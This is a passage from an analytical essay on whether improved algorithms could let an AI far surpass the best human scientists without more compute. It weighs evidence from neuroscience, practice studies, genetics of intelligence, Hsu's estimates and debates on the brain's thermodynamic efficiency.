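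The brains of other scientists have been no more informative. *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence*, a review of the biology of intelligence, reports that anatomists have examined them since the 1830s without learning much. The brain that the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss left to the University of Göttingen was fairly ordinary in weight. In 2013 the neuroscientist Renate Schweizer discovered that the jar labeled with his name held the brain of a physician, Conrad Heinrich Fuchs. Someone had probably swapped the two brains soon after both men died in 1855. Researchers had scanned Fuchs's brain in the 1990s, thinking it was Gauss's.

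Falk also noticed a knob-shaped fold in the part of Einstein's cortex that controlled his left hand, similar to one that other researchers had found in string players. Einstein had played the violin since childhood. If practice produced the fold, some of what looks like unusual hardware was the result of learning.

### Larger and faster neurons

Brains of equal volume can still differ in their neurons. In *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence*, Goriounova, Heyer and colleagues (2018) examined living neurons from people who had taken an intelligence test. When surgeons operate deep inside the temporal lobe to treat epilepsy or a tumour, they must remove some healthy cortex to get there. The team collected this tissue from 46 patients and studied its pyramidal neurons, the large cells that make up most of the cortex.

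Researchers traced the dendrites of 72 neurons from 25 patients and found that patients with higher IQs had longer dendrites, with a correlation of 0.51. In 31 patients, they measured how fast the voltage rises when a neuron fires. This speed correlated with IQ at 0.41 for the first impulse in a series and 0.46 at 20 to 40 impulses a second. The rise slows in every neuron as it fires repeatedly, but it slowed less in patients with IQs above 100, falling to 84 percent of its initial speed, compared with 74 percent in those below 100.

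Goriounova and colleagues also built computer models of the neurons they had traced, to see why longer dendrites might help. In the models, neurons with longer dendrites produced steeper impulses and could match the timing of their firing to faster changes in input. The largest neurons kept up with inputs that varied 400 to 500 times a second, while smaller ones began to fail at about 200. Each impulse would therefore carry more precise information, a hardware advantage that a count of operations would not capture.

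With 25 people, a measured correlation of 0.51 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.75. The first scanning study of brain volume also reported a correlation of 0.51, and later studies found one about half as large. The patients' IQs ran from 62 to 125, so none was close to 4 SD above the mean. The team had fewer than three traced neurons per patient on average.

Even if the correlation is right, it doesn't imply a tenfold difference in hardware. The dendrites of one neuron had an average total length of about 14.7 millimetres, with a standard deviation (SD) of 4. Someone 4 SD above the mean in IQ should then have dendrites about 2 SD, or roughly 55 percent, longer. The total number of synapses might rise by less than that, because fewer large neurons fit into the same volume. Goriounova and colleagues cite a supporting 2018 brain imaging study by Erhan Genç's group,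 in which healthy people with higher intelligence scores had less densely packed dendrites.

Differences of this kind are much larger between species. *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence* reports that pyramidal neurons in the outer layers of human cortex have dendrites three times as large as those of rodents and macaques, and that human synapses can transfer information at up to nine times the rate of a mouse's. Neurons may therefore matter a great deal to intelligence. But a comparison between species may not explain differences among scientists, and Einstein's brain fits the pattern badly. Anderson and Harvey found that his cortex was thin and its neurons densely packed.

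The direction of causation is also unclear. Rats that grow up with toys and companions develop more dendritic branches than rats in bare cages. In a 1993 study of 20 brains, Bob Jacobs and colleagues reported that people with more education had longer dendrites in a language area of the cortex. Long dendrites may help people learn, or years of learning may lengthen dendrites, and a single measurement late in life cannot separate the two.

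The evidence on wiring is weaker. *Structural architecture and brain network efficiency link polygenic scores to intelligence* (2023) reports a correlation of only 0.09 between test scores and how efficiently white-matter fibres connect the brain's regions, and 0.15 between test scores and the surface area of the cortex. Average cortical thickness and the efficiency of the brain's networks at rest showed no relationship with scores.

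If the best thinkers had much more compute, we might expect their brains to use more energy on a hard problem. In 1988, the psychologist Richard Haier and colleagues measured how much glucose the brains of eight men used during a reasoning test, and found that those with higher scores used less. Later results were mixed. *Intelligence and Neural Efficiency* (2009), a review by Aljoscha Neubauer and Andreas Fink, concluded that this pattern holds mainly for easy or moderately difficult tasks, and that more able people sometimes show more brain activity on hard problems. None of this work found that high scorers' brains used several times as much energy as other people's.

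Haier's group followed up in 1992 by scanning people before and after they had practised the video game Tetris for four to eight weeks. Their scores rose about sevenfold, while their brains used less glucose during play than at the start. This small experiment may be more useful for Vivek's question than any study of Einstein's brain, because the same people, with the same brains, achieved several times as much through what they had learned.

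### Three things that software could mean in a person

Two similar brains can differ in more than how much they have practiced Tetris. A person's "software" could be the learning system they were born with, what they have since learned, or how they use their time and attention. Einstein could have been exceptional in any of these, and an AI developer would have something different to copy in each case.

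The inherited learning system includes the initial layout of the brain and the rules by which experience changes its synapses. Someone with a better one would learn more from the same lesson. Its AI counterpart is the architecture together with the learning algorithm. Improvements to these would support the argument most, because they could improve everything the system goes on to learn. But developers can't usually install a new learning algorithm in a finished model and benefit immediately. As Cannell pointed out in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a network's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) depend on the architecture and algorithm that produced them, so a better design requires a new training run. That run need not use more compute than the old one, but developers still have to pay for it, as well as for the experiments that led to the better design.

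What a person has learned includes facts, mathematical techniques, and ways of seeing a problem. In an AI, most of this is in the weights. Adding to it normally takes more training and therefore more compute, unless the developers find training data that teaches the same thing with less compute. Einstein needed about eight years to get from his first idea for general relativity to the final equations, and a good physics student can now learn the theory in a term or two. Learning it does not give the student Einstein's ability as a physicist, which suggests that his advantage was not just knowledge that he could write down.

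Unlike a physics department, an AI company can copy an exceptional model once it has trained one. Copying the weights also copies whatever the model knows but could not explain. The first copy might be as expensive as ever to train, but each later copy needs only the compute to run it. If Einstein's advantage was knowledge he could not explain, a company would not need to understand that kind of advantage to reproduce it.

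A person's use of attention and time includes choosing a problem, being willing to stay with it and judging when to drop a bad idea. The AI counterpart is partly in the instructions and scaffolding around a model, which determine which approaches it tries and when it gives up. Developers can change these without retraining the model. Dividing the same amount of reasoning differently needs no extra compute, but letting the model reason for longer does. Instructions can only achieve so much, though, because telling a student to choose important problems that are nearly ripe for solution doesn't teach the student to recognise them. That takes research taste, most of which a model would have to learn in training.

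In the exchange about Einsteins and average scientists, Vivek said that a tenfold advantage was unlikely to be anywhere close to purely genetic, and suggested that it might depend partly on the path someone's learning took. Vivek's intuition was that "some software tweaks" should make the high end easier to reach reliably. Cannell likewise held that intelligence comes from genes and culturally transmitted ideas acting together, much as an artificial network's ability comes from its design and its training data. They agree more about the source of the gap than about its implications. If the learning path matters, an AI developer may be able to find a better order for teaching a model. But each attempt requires another training run, and an order that brings a model to the level of the best humans may not take it any further.

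### Practice as extra training

Cannell argues that exceptional programmers have had extra practice, a difference that brain scans can't detect. This challenges the second premise because the AI counterpart of practice is training, which takes compute.

Compounding can turn a moderate difference in hours worked into a much larger difference in ability. Suppose two physicists start with identical brains and equal research ability, which doubles with every 5,000 hours of concentrated work because each thing learned makes the next easier to learn. After 10,000 hours, the first physicist's ability has doubled twice, to four times its starting level. After 25,000 hours, the second's has doubled five times, to 32 times its starting level. The second has worked two and a half times as long and is eight times as able.

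Einstein's youth fits this account. He was studying geometry on his own at 12 and had taught himself calculus by about 16. He recalled first wondering at 16 what he would see if he chased a beam of light, and he published special relativity ten years later. Cannell makes a similar claim about humans as a species, describing their brains as ordinary primate brains that are larger and take longer to train, perhaps twice as long.

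Practice doesn't add to a person's total computation as it does to an AI's, because a brain keeps running whatever its owner does. Einstein's brain had probably performed no more computation by the age of 26 than anyone else's, but more of it was about physics. The equivalent for an AI would be to keep total training compute fixed and use a larger share of it for physics, at the expense of other subjects. This soon reaches a limit, after which more practice requires more compute. Someone awake for 16 hours a day has about 5,800 waking hours a year. If an average physicist spends 2,000 of them on physics, even a physicist who thought about nothing else could manage only about three times as many.

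Studies of chess suggest that hours of practice are only part of the explanation. Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli (2007) asked 104 Argentine players how much they had practised. Those who became masters needed about 11,000 hours on average, but one took about 3,000 and another more than 23,000, nearly eight times as long. An early start also seemed to help. About one in four of those who began playing seriously by the age of 12 reached international level, compared with one in 55 of those who began later, though talented children may also be the ones who start early.

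In *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (2014), Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald combined studies of many skills. Differences in practice accounted for 26 percent of the variation in performance at games and 21 percent in music, but less than 1 percent in professions. Professional performance is hard to measure, and few of the studies concerned anything like theoretical physics. Still, if hours of practice were the main cause of the gap between scientists, we would expect a stronger relationship between practice and professional performance.

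An eightfold difference in how fast people learn chess comes closer to supporting the inference from Einstein, because it reflects how much people gain from the same amount of practice. The difference might come from a better inherited learning system, which would be good news for an AI developer. But it might equally come from a good teacher, skills the player already had, or neurons that respond faster. A good teacher would correspond to better training data, which developers can supply, while faster neurons might correspond only to a faster chip.

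Some human advantages would help an AI little even if its developers could copy them. Cannell thought the mathematician John von Neumann combined ordinary genius with a rare ability to do long calculations in his head. That ability was very useful before fast computers existed and, in Cannell's view, made people overestimate his other abilities. An AI that can run a calculator program can already do such calculations.

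The second premise therefore holds in the form the argument mostly needs. The best scientists do not have brains several times larger than other people's, and nothing in the work on neurons or energy suggests that they have several times the compute. The third premise is much less secure. Einstein's brain weighed 1,230 grams, which is consistent with his advantage coming from either a better learning rule or dendrites 50% longer than other people's. If it came from the learning rule, an AI developer who discovered the rule might need to change only a few lines of code. If it came from the dendrites, the developer would have learned that slightly more powerful hardware helps.

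## Whether ability can keep rising past the best humans

The fourth premise is that better software could take an AI well past the best humans at the same compute. This is hard to test because there are no better humans to observe, but the way ability varies among people gives some evidence about whether the best are close to a limit.

Such a limit could have three causes. Human genes might be unable to build a better brain than the best so far. The brain might already be so efficient that no mind of any design could do better with the same amount of compute. Or the task might stop rewarding extra ability, as in noughts and crosses, where two careful ten-year-olds always draw and smarter players could do no better. The first limit would not apply to an AI with a different design, and the third may apply to only some tasks.

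### Better copies and better designs

In the discussion under *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell argued for a plateau on the grounds that evolution generates designs at random, more intelligent people have only slightly more children than average, and new mutations lower ability.

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, had already described how people could differ greatly in ability and still have the same upper limit. Writing for AI Impacts, she imagined a yard full of rocket cars that look almost the same, though some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. A crawling car may be a rocket car with a broken fuel tank, which its owner can fix in an afternoon because someone has already done the design work. Someone building a car from scratch, who has not yet matched the slowest car in the yard, may need two centuries of engineering to match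 the repaired one. So even though the cars look alike, the builder may not overtake the fastest soon after passing the slowest.

The smartest people may be better copies of the same design as everyone else. Grace's most extreme example is a dead person's brain, which can closely resemble a living one. She wrote that AI passed "dead-human-level" years ago, and that nobody took this as a sign that it was about to overtake living people.

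Grace argued against the idea that AI would cross the human range almost instantly. Her analogy of damaged cars also suggests a ceiling on ability, because repairs can't make a car faster than an undamaged one.

New mutations would keep damaged copies in circulation. Suppose that parents pass on a newly damaged copy of a certain gene once in every 100,000 times, and that people who carry a damaged copy have 1 percent fewer children than others. Damaged copies become more common until natural selection removes them as fast as new mutations supply them:

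frequency = rate of new damage ÷ loss of children = 0.00001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.001.

At that point one copy in a thousand is damaged. If 10,000 genes behave like this and everyone has two copies of each, the average person has 20 damaged copies. Geneticists call this burden mutational load.

Whether the load puts the ceiling near the best humans depends on how many damaged copies people carry. If the average is 20, and the copies are independent and equally harmful, the count varies between people with an SD of √20, or about 4.5. A person with none would be 20 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 4.5 SD better than average. About one person in 500 million would have none, or some 200 of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived. Cannell would then be right, since the most intelligent people in history would have been as intelligent as the human design allows.

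More generally, if the average person carries m harmful variants of this kind, the flawless copy is

m ÷ √m = √m

With 1,000 small defects instead of 20 larger ones, a person with none would be 32 SD above the mean, and nobody has ever come close. Vivek raised a related point in his reply to Cannell, asking whether the smartest person alive should be nearly free of harmful mutations. Vivek also offered two other explanations for why people differ: helpful mutations that have not finished spreading, and variants that improve intelligence but harm health or fertility.

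### Common variants and rare damage

Later in the same thread, a participant recalled the independent researcher Gwern saying that modern genetic studies had debunked the theory that IQ differences come mostly from mutational load. The load still had a sizeable effect, but most of the variation seemed to come from the combined small effects of many common variants, as with height. Later studies mostly support this concession, which removes much of the basis for Cannell's ceiling.

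A variant is a place in the DNA where people differ. Natural selection usually keeps a very harmful variant rare, so a common one must have a small effect, or benefits that make up for its harm. Van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues (2026) analysed 490,700 people in *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power*, the largest study of common variants and intelligence so far. Many of these people had never taken the UK Biobank reasoning test, so the researchers estimated their scores from 82 other things known about them. They found 620 separate common variants associated with intelligence. Such a variant typically shifts a person's score by less than a tenth of an SD.

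Common variants together explained about 16 percent of the variation in these scores, or 23 percent when the team used only tests from the volunteers' first visit. Studies of twins and siblings attribute 60 to 80 percent of the variation in general intelligence to genes. Part of the difference comes from noise in the test. Correcting the 23 percent for a retest correlation of about 0.6 raises it to about 38 percent. The rest of the difference may come from rare variants that these methods miss, or twin studies may overstate the role of genes.

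Even the smaller figure may include more than the direct effect of a person's own genes, because parents provide a home as well as genes, and people tend to marry others like themselves. *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*, which puts the share for common variants in adults at 20 percent, says the contribution of these other factors is still debated. Van den Berg and colleagues compared children with their own parents and estimated direct effects at 21 percent, though with a wide margin of error.

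Height gives an idea of how far such research might go. According to *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals*, an earlier study of 5.4 million people found 12,111 common variants associated with height. These variants account for about 40 percent of the variation in height, half of what family studies attribute to genes.

Van den Berg and colleagues identified 26 genes in which rare variants affect test scores. All the effects were negative, typically between a quarter of an SD and a full SD, and mutations in 14 of the genes were already known to cause developmental disorders. *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* (Fenner, Holmans and colleagues, 2026) likewise found lower general cognition among people with rare damaging variants, in a sample of 76,783 people without schizophrenia. Both teams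 looked at variants likely to disable or damage a protein, so they had little chance of finding improvements. Their results show that mutational load exists, but not that it explains why one physicist is better than another.

Rare damage also seems to matter more at the bottom of many traits than at the top. *Common Variants Show Predicted Polygenic Effects on Height in the Tails* reports that the tallest 1 percent of people carry about as many height-increasing variants as their height would predict. The shortest 0.25 percent carry more of these variants than expected, which suggests something else, perhaps a rare mutation, made them short. Souaiaia, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for 74 traits in *Distinct genetic architecture in the tails of complex traits*. For traits where people with higher values had more children, the shortfall in what common variants explained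 was four times as large in the lowest 1 percent as in the highest 1 percent.

If intelligence follows the same pattern, Grace's comparison to broken cars fits people with severe impairments well but average physicists poorly. An average physicist would have no such impairment, only fewer of the favorable genetic variants than Einstein, out of thousands of common ones. Einstein's own combination would still be far from the best possible.

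### Hsu's extrapolation

In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), the physicist Stephen Hsu tries to estimate how intelligent someone with the best possible draw of genetic variants would be. He assumes that about 10,000 variants affect intelligence and that their effects simply add up. One SD then corresponds to about √10,000 = 100 variants. Von Neumann, whom Hsu puts at 6 SD above the mean, would have had about 600 more favourable variants than the average person. Someone with nearly all 10,000 favourable variants would be about 100 SD above the mean.

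Hsu made the same argument for a general audience in the Nautilus article *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, this time giving the figure as an IQ of more than 1,000. He doubted that IQ would still mean anything at that level, but was confident that such a person would far exceed anyone who has lived.

A hundred SD is too high even on Hsu's own assumptions. He leaves out how common each variant is, "for simplicity", but elsewhere he gives an example in which the unfavourable version of each variant has a frequency of 10 percent. The average person in that example carries 1,000 unfavourable versions, and someone 3 SD above the mean carries 900. Each SD therefore corresponds to about 33 variants, and removing all 1,000 would raise the average person by about 30 SD.

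The estimate should shrink further, because genes explain only part of the differences in test scores. If these variants account for 16 percent of the variation, as in van den Berg and colleagues' main analysis, raising their combined effect by one SD raises the score by √0.16 = 0.4 SD. The gain is then about 12 SD, still twice von Neumann's lead over the average person.

This best possible person is the same as the flawless copy, because most of the variants in Hsu's model are harmful ones that have stayed fairly uncommon. So Hsu and Cannell agree that the human design has a ceiling, but disagree about how far above the best humans it is. Chance could not have produced the flawless person, because with 10,000 variants and a 90 percent chance of getting the better version of each, the odds of getting all the better versions are about one in 10⁴⁵⁸.

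Hsu's estimate that 10,000 variants affect intelligence is uncertain. He compared the DNA of several thousand people and found that a difference of one SD in intelligence went with about 40 differences in their variants, but he estimated that random noise could produce an apparent difference of 50 to 100. Researchers later found 12,111 variants for height, which makes his figure for intelligence more plausible but does not confirm it.

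He has better support for the claim that effects add up. The IQs of identical twins raised apart correlated at 0.77, while those of ordinary siblings raised apart, who share half as much DNA, correlated at 0.38. If intelligence depended mainly on rare combinations of genetic variants, siblings would seldom share a whole combination, and their correlation would be much less than half that of identical twins.

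### What breeders have achieved

Plant and animal breeders have moved populations far beyond their original range of variation. Hsu quotes the geneticist James Crow on an experiment with maize that began in the late nineteenth century. Breeders selected some plants for high oil content and others for low, and after more than 100 generations the two strains differed by about 32 of the original population's standard deviations. The high-oil strain was still improving. Farm chickens lay nearly one egg a day, compared with about one a month for wild chickens. Broiler chickens have more than quadrupled in size since 1957.

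The maize figure is the gap between the high and low strains, so the rise from the starting point was smaller. Even so, the oiliest plant in the original field was far below the limit for maize.

Oil content is a much simpler trait than ability in physics, though. Breeders can measure it directly, and a plant can store more oil without coordinating thousands of parts in a new way. We can't assume that a brain would respond as well. Some biologists have objected bluntly to Hsu. *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (Freethought Blogs, 2016) ridicules the idea that setting every gene to its maximum would produce a superhuman, and adds that nobody really knows what even an IQ of 100 means.

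One reason for doubt is that variants may interact. In Hsu's example, nearly everyone has between 900 and 1,100 unfavourable variants. Over that narrow range, intelligence could appear to rise in a straight line as the number of variants falls, even if it would level off long before the number reached zero. Hsu acknowledges that living things contain complex systems of interdependent parts, but he argues that people differ mainly in how such systems combine. This is a good reason to expect the effects of variants to add up among ordinary people, but a weaker reason to expect the same for somebody 12 or 30 SD above the mean.

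Trade-offs are another problem. Vivek suggested that a gene might improve intelligence but require more energy or nutrients, or disrupt another part of the body. Fast-growing broiler chickens, for example, are prone to leg and heart problems. Such trade-offs might explain why natural selection has not already spread the favourable variants, and they could make the flawless person ill or infertile. They would be less of a problem for an AI, because it doesn't have to grow in a womb or live on 2,000 calories a day.

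Scores based on common variants also start to fail within the existing human range. In one of Souaiaia and colleagues' examples, variation in red blood cell size, people with the top 5 percent of genetic scores should have had 4.1 times the usual odds of being in the highest 1 percent, but they had only 1.8 times. Rare variants with large effects seem to cause much of the shortfall. In the 11 traits where adding these variants clearly helped, it reduced the shortfall by about half on average. Because predictions can be this far off at 2 or 3 SD, a prediction for 12 SD deserves little trust.

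Alexander compared an IQ of 1,000 to a food supplement so good that it made you five light years tall, but in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* he considered what would follow if Hsu were right. He imagined a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If evolution had raised humans that far above other animals, a person could lose much of their intelligence to harmful mutations and still be far smarter than a chimpanzee. The human range would then be wide, which would be consistent with AI taking decades to cross it in chess. But evolution would also have covered an enormous distance in a short time, which Alexander thought would suggest that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design works. He compared it to a hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding more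 hydrogen.

Adding more hydrogen sounds like adding more compute, which the fourth premise rules out. Hsu's argument has a similar weakness, because some favourable variants probably work by building a larger brain or longer dendrites. If the correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and test scores held that far out, a person 12 SD above the mean would have a brain about 27 percent larger than average. That increase is modest compared with the gain in ability, but it still means the hardware has changed.

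An AI developer also can't repeat the procedure. In a comment on Grace's article, a reader asked whether computers might quickly become better copies of the same design. Grace replied that the leading AI is by definition the best anyone has built, and that it would be strange if a field with so much effort behind it had a good design but only broken examples of it. Digital copies are also exact, so, as Cannell noted, they shouldn't accumulate mutations as people do. Hsu's flawless human would show that a brain can be much better than Einstein's, but the developer couldn't learn from that what to change in a program.

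### Why nobody has been ten times von Neumann

Cannell had another argument for a plateau. He did not accept that von Neumann was ten times as able as Einstein, or even as the mathematician Terence Tao or the chess champion Garry Kasparov. He wrote that about 100 billion people have lived, so if ability did not level off, there should have been at least a few people 10 or 100 times as able as von Neumann, and he saw no evidence of any.

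This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the best of 100 billion people should be only about 0.7 SD better than the best of one billion. In a normal distribution, one person in a billion is more than 6.0 SD above the mean, which is where Hsu puts von Neumann, and one in 100 billion is more than 6.7 SD above it. The difference is small because the distribution thins out so quickly.

Now suppose that scientific output triples with every SD of ability, with no ceiling at all. Shockley's laboratories suggest something similar, since a 55-fold difference over 4 SD is a factor of 2.7 per SD. The best person who ever lived should then be

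3^(6.7 − 6.0) = 3^0.7 ≈ 2.2

times as productive as von Neumann. A tenfold lead would take another 2.1 SD, which puts the person at about 8.1 SD. Only about one person in 3.5 million billion is that far above the mean, so we would expect to find one only after some 35,000 times as many people had lived.

We should therefore expect to find nobody ten times as productive as von Neumann, whether or not human ability has a ceiling just above his. The absence of such a person is no evidence of a ceiling, but it is evidence against a much steeper relationship between ability and output. If output rose 25-fold or more with each SD, the best of 100 billion people would have been about ten times as productive as von Neumann.

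The calculation favors Cannell's side in one way, because it counts all 100 billion people even though most of them lived when almost nobody could read. He partly acknowledged this by saying that most had lived a while ago. If only 10 billion had any chance to do science, the best of them would be at about 6.4 SD and only 1.5 times as productive as von Neumann. But von Neumann may not have been one in a billion. If he was one in 100 million, the best of 100 billion people would be about 3.3 times as productive as he was, which is still well short of ten times.

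The physicist Lev Landau's ranking of his colleagues shows the same crowding at the top. Hsu writes in the Nautilus article that each class on Landau's scale had ten times the impact of the next. Landau put Heisenberg, Bohr and Dirac in class 1 and himself in class 2.5, which he later raised to 2. He put Einstein in class 0.5, which implies about three times Dirac's impact. The ranking is one man's opinion, but it fits a distribution in which the very best are close together only because there are so few of them.

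### Whether extra ability still helps at the top

Hsu's best evidence that differences in test scores still matter to achievement among very high scorers is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth. The study began with children who scored in about the top 1 percent on an ability test by the age of 13 and followed them into middle age. Hsu compares the highest scorers, whom he puts at the level of one in 10,000 or above, with the lowest-scoring group in the study. The highest scorers were six times as likely to hold a patent, almost eight times as likely to have tenure in science or engineering at a leading American university, and 18 times as likely to have a doctorate in those subjects.

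The graph in Hsu's lecture notes shows odds ratios, which exaggerate differences in fairly common outcomes. If 3 percent of the lowest group earned such a doctorate, an odds ratio of 18 would mean that 36 percent of the highest group did, which is 12 times as many. That is still a large difference, given that both groups tested in the top 1 percent. The groups were perhaps 1.5 SD apart, so a sixfold difference in patents is roughly threefold per SD.

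Opportunity may explain some of this. A child with an outstanding score may get better teachers, a scholarship or more encouragement, all of which would make a doctorate more likely. Earning a patent or a tenured job is also a much smaller achievement than developing general relativity.

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that circumstances, rather than a lack of intelligence, hold gifted people back. He accepted that someone with an IQ of 130 will usually achieve more than someone with an IQ of 70, but saw no evidence that an IQ of 170 leads to more impact than one of 130. He noted that Richard Feynman reported an IQ of 126, while most people with far higher scores never solve an important problem. On this view, a much more intelligent AI would still be limited by its surroundings.

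The precocious children are evidence against a threshold at 130, since the top 1 percent begins at an IQ of about 135. Feynman's score of 126 is weaker evidence than it seems. About 27,000 times as many people have an IQ above 126 as above 170. Suppose output triples with every standard deviation, so that someone at 170 is about 25 times as likely to make a great discovery as someone at 126. There would still be roughly a thousand great discoverers below 170 for every one above it. We should therefore expect to find a famous physicist with a score of 126, even if ability matters a great deal.

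Samples of scientists are more informative than single cases. In 1952 the psychologist Anne Roe published a study of 64 eminent scientists, including the physicists Luis Alvarez and Julian Schwinger. According to Hsu, their median scores on a difficult test were about 4 SD above the general mean in both mathematical and verbal ability, whereas most research scientists are about 2 SD or more above it. This suggests that ability still matters well above Chollet's threshold. It doesn't show that ability is enough, and Chollet is surely right that many people as able as Roe's scientists have lived without schools, money or free time.

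His argument applies less well to AI. A gifted farm worker in 1850 could not get into a laboratory, but a company that has paid to train an exceptional AI will give it good problems and whatever equipment it can use. Other circumstances would still limit the AI, which may have to wait months for an experiment however clever it is.

For some tasks, though, the limit comes from the task itself. Cannell thinks Go is so simple that, beyond quite a small size, a larger neural network doesn't predict the game any better, and that most of a brain's vast network is wasted on it. A commenter objected that AI had also beaten people at Dota 2, a much more complicated video game. Cannell answered that Dota 2 is only slightly more complicated, because a single core of a cheap processor can simulate its whole world, and suggested driving as a better test.

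Even in simple games, the best human players are not near the limit. One of Alexander's readers pointed out that a program on a phone can beat Magnus Carlsen, then the world chess champion. Cannell calls the real world "essentially infinitely vaster and more complex than Go", and he sees no size beyond which larger networks would stop getting better at predicting it. By his account, greater ability should stay useful in science as a whole for a long time, even if it stops helping in an individual field once someone has solved its main problems.

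### What "30 times von Neumann" could mean

To check that they understood each other, Vivek described an opponent who expects that tripling the compute of a human-level AI, and improving its algorithms as much as evolution improved on the chimpanzee's, would produce something like 30 or 1,000 von Neumanns. He then summarized Cannell's position as holding that no practical use of three times human-level compute would produce even 30 von Neumanns, however much research went into the algorithms. Cannell said that this sounded about right.

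Vivek admitted to not being sure what "30 times" should mean, and suggested three comparisons, using "ASI" for an artificial superintelligence:

- 1,000 scientists and 30 von Neumanns against 1,000 scientists and one ASI
- 30 von Neumanns against one ASI
- 3,000 von Neumanns against 100 ASIs.

With 1,000 other scientists present, the newcomers contribute only what the others would not have done anyway. An ASI that was especially good at choosing research problems would do well here, because it could direct everyone else. Without the other scientists, the 30 von Neumanns have the advantage of dividing the work, which helps with 30 separate problems but much less with a single long proof, where each step depends on the one before. The third comparison probably favors the ASIs most. Three thousand von Neumanns might solve every problem within von Neumann's reach and then get in one another's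 way, while an ASI might solve problems that no number of von Neumanns could.

Because people's work overlaps, a mind may not need to be 30 times as productive as von Neumann to match 30 of him. If a group's output grows with the square root of its size, 30 von Neumanns would produce about 5.5 times as much as one. If output also triples with each SD of ability, a single mind would match the group at about 7.6 SD, but would need to be at about 9.1 SD to be 30 times as productive as von Neumann. So Cannell and Vivek could disagree about whether an AI was worth 30 von Neumanns even if they agreed about everything it would be able to do.

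## How close the brain comes to the limit of science per unit of compute

Unlike a limit on what human genes can build, a limit on how much science anything can do with a given amount of compute would apply to software. If von Neumann's brain was already close to that limit, the fourth premise would be false.

People who argue about the brain's efficiency often mean different things by it. Hardware efficiency is the number of operations a machine performs per joule of energy, while software efficiency is how much it achieves with each operation. For example, a computer can alphabetize a million names by comparing every name with every other, which takes about 500 billion comparisons. A good sorting method takes about 20 million, which is 25,000 times fewer. A newer chip would use less electricity with either method but would make just as many comparisons.

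Nobody has proved a limit for intelligence like the one known for sorting. Mathematicians have proved that any method that sorts a million names by comparing them needs about 18.5 million comparisons on average, so good sorting programs can barely be improved.

In Cannell's formula for intelligence, FLOP per joule times joules is just the number of FLOP, so the formula shortens to

intelligence = (intelligence per FLOP) × FLOP.

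The dollar version simplifies in the same way. With compute fixed, only the first factor can change. A brain could use the least energy physically possible for every operation and still run a poor algorithm.

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell defines intelligence as the mutual information, measured in bits, between the actions an agent could take now and the states of the world it could later observe. An agent that can reliably bring about any one of 1,024 futures has 10 bits, and one that can choose among a million has about 20. Doubling the number of bits squares the number of futures, so twice the intelligence per FLOP could mean far more than twice the science.

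Energy costs too little to matter much here. A commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* thought nothing important depended on the energy question, even if an AI used a thousand times as much power as a brain. A brain runs on 10 to 20 watts, so at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a thousand times that power would cost $1 to $2 an hour.

### The brain and the thermodynamic limit

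Energy became central to the debate because of a passage that Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021. He was arguing that an AI could be much more efficient than a brain, and he compared the brain with a limit from physics. A computer that erases one bit of information must give off a minimum amount of heat, known as Landauer's limit:

energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2 ≈ 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature,

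where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Yudkowsky put the brain at about half a million times worse than the limit, because a neuron has to pump thousands of ions (charged atoms) in and out of each stretch of its fibres before it can fire again. He contrasted this with ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes the cell's fuel. It may be close to 100 percent efficient, but it has existed for over 1.5 billion years. The software for general intelligence is much newer than neurons, and he expected it to be less than 1 percent as efficient as the theoretical maximum.

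Only the claim about software concerns the fourth premise, and the energy figures give that claim little support. We can't infer from wasteful ion pumps whether the algorithm that runs on them is good. At most, the pumps show that evolution can leave a large inefficiency in place for hundreds of millions of years.

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell used the brain's energy efficiency to argue against a sudden takeoff. He argued that if the brain is already near the practical limits of hardware, an AI as good as a brain will arrive only when chips are near those limits too, leaving little room for further improvement. A reader doubted this order, since developers might find algorithms as capable as the brain's before chips get near those limits.

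In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* and its sequel, Cannell replied that Yudkowsky's limit applies to machines nobody knows how to build. He estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second on 10 watts, which is about 620,000 electronvolts per operation. Half a million times less energy would be about 1 electronvolt. By his estimate, that is barely enough to erase one bit reliably, whereas a synapse has to read a stored value, multiply by it and store a result. He estimated that the multiplication alone takes about 6,000 electronvolts, and thought that most of the brain's energy goes to carrying signals.

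The LessWrong user DaemonicSigil objected in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) that the laws of physics don't require any of this energy use. A computer can recover most of the energy it uses to represent a bit, and has to lose only 0.02 electronvolts when it erases the bit, however reliable the erasure. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers erases at most 16 bits, so it has to lose at most 16 × 0.02 = 0.32 electronvolts. Moving information requires no minimum amount of energy. A hard disk drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and superconducting wires, some of which work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, could carry signals on Earth with almost no energy loss.

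Cannell replied that he had meant conventional computers, which, like the brain, lose the energy in each bit, and agreed that he should have said so more carefully. He thinks reversible computers, which recover that energy, might never be practical at room temperature. This is a reasonable engineering judgement, but it sets a much weaker limit than a law of physics would, and inventors have more ways around it.

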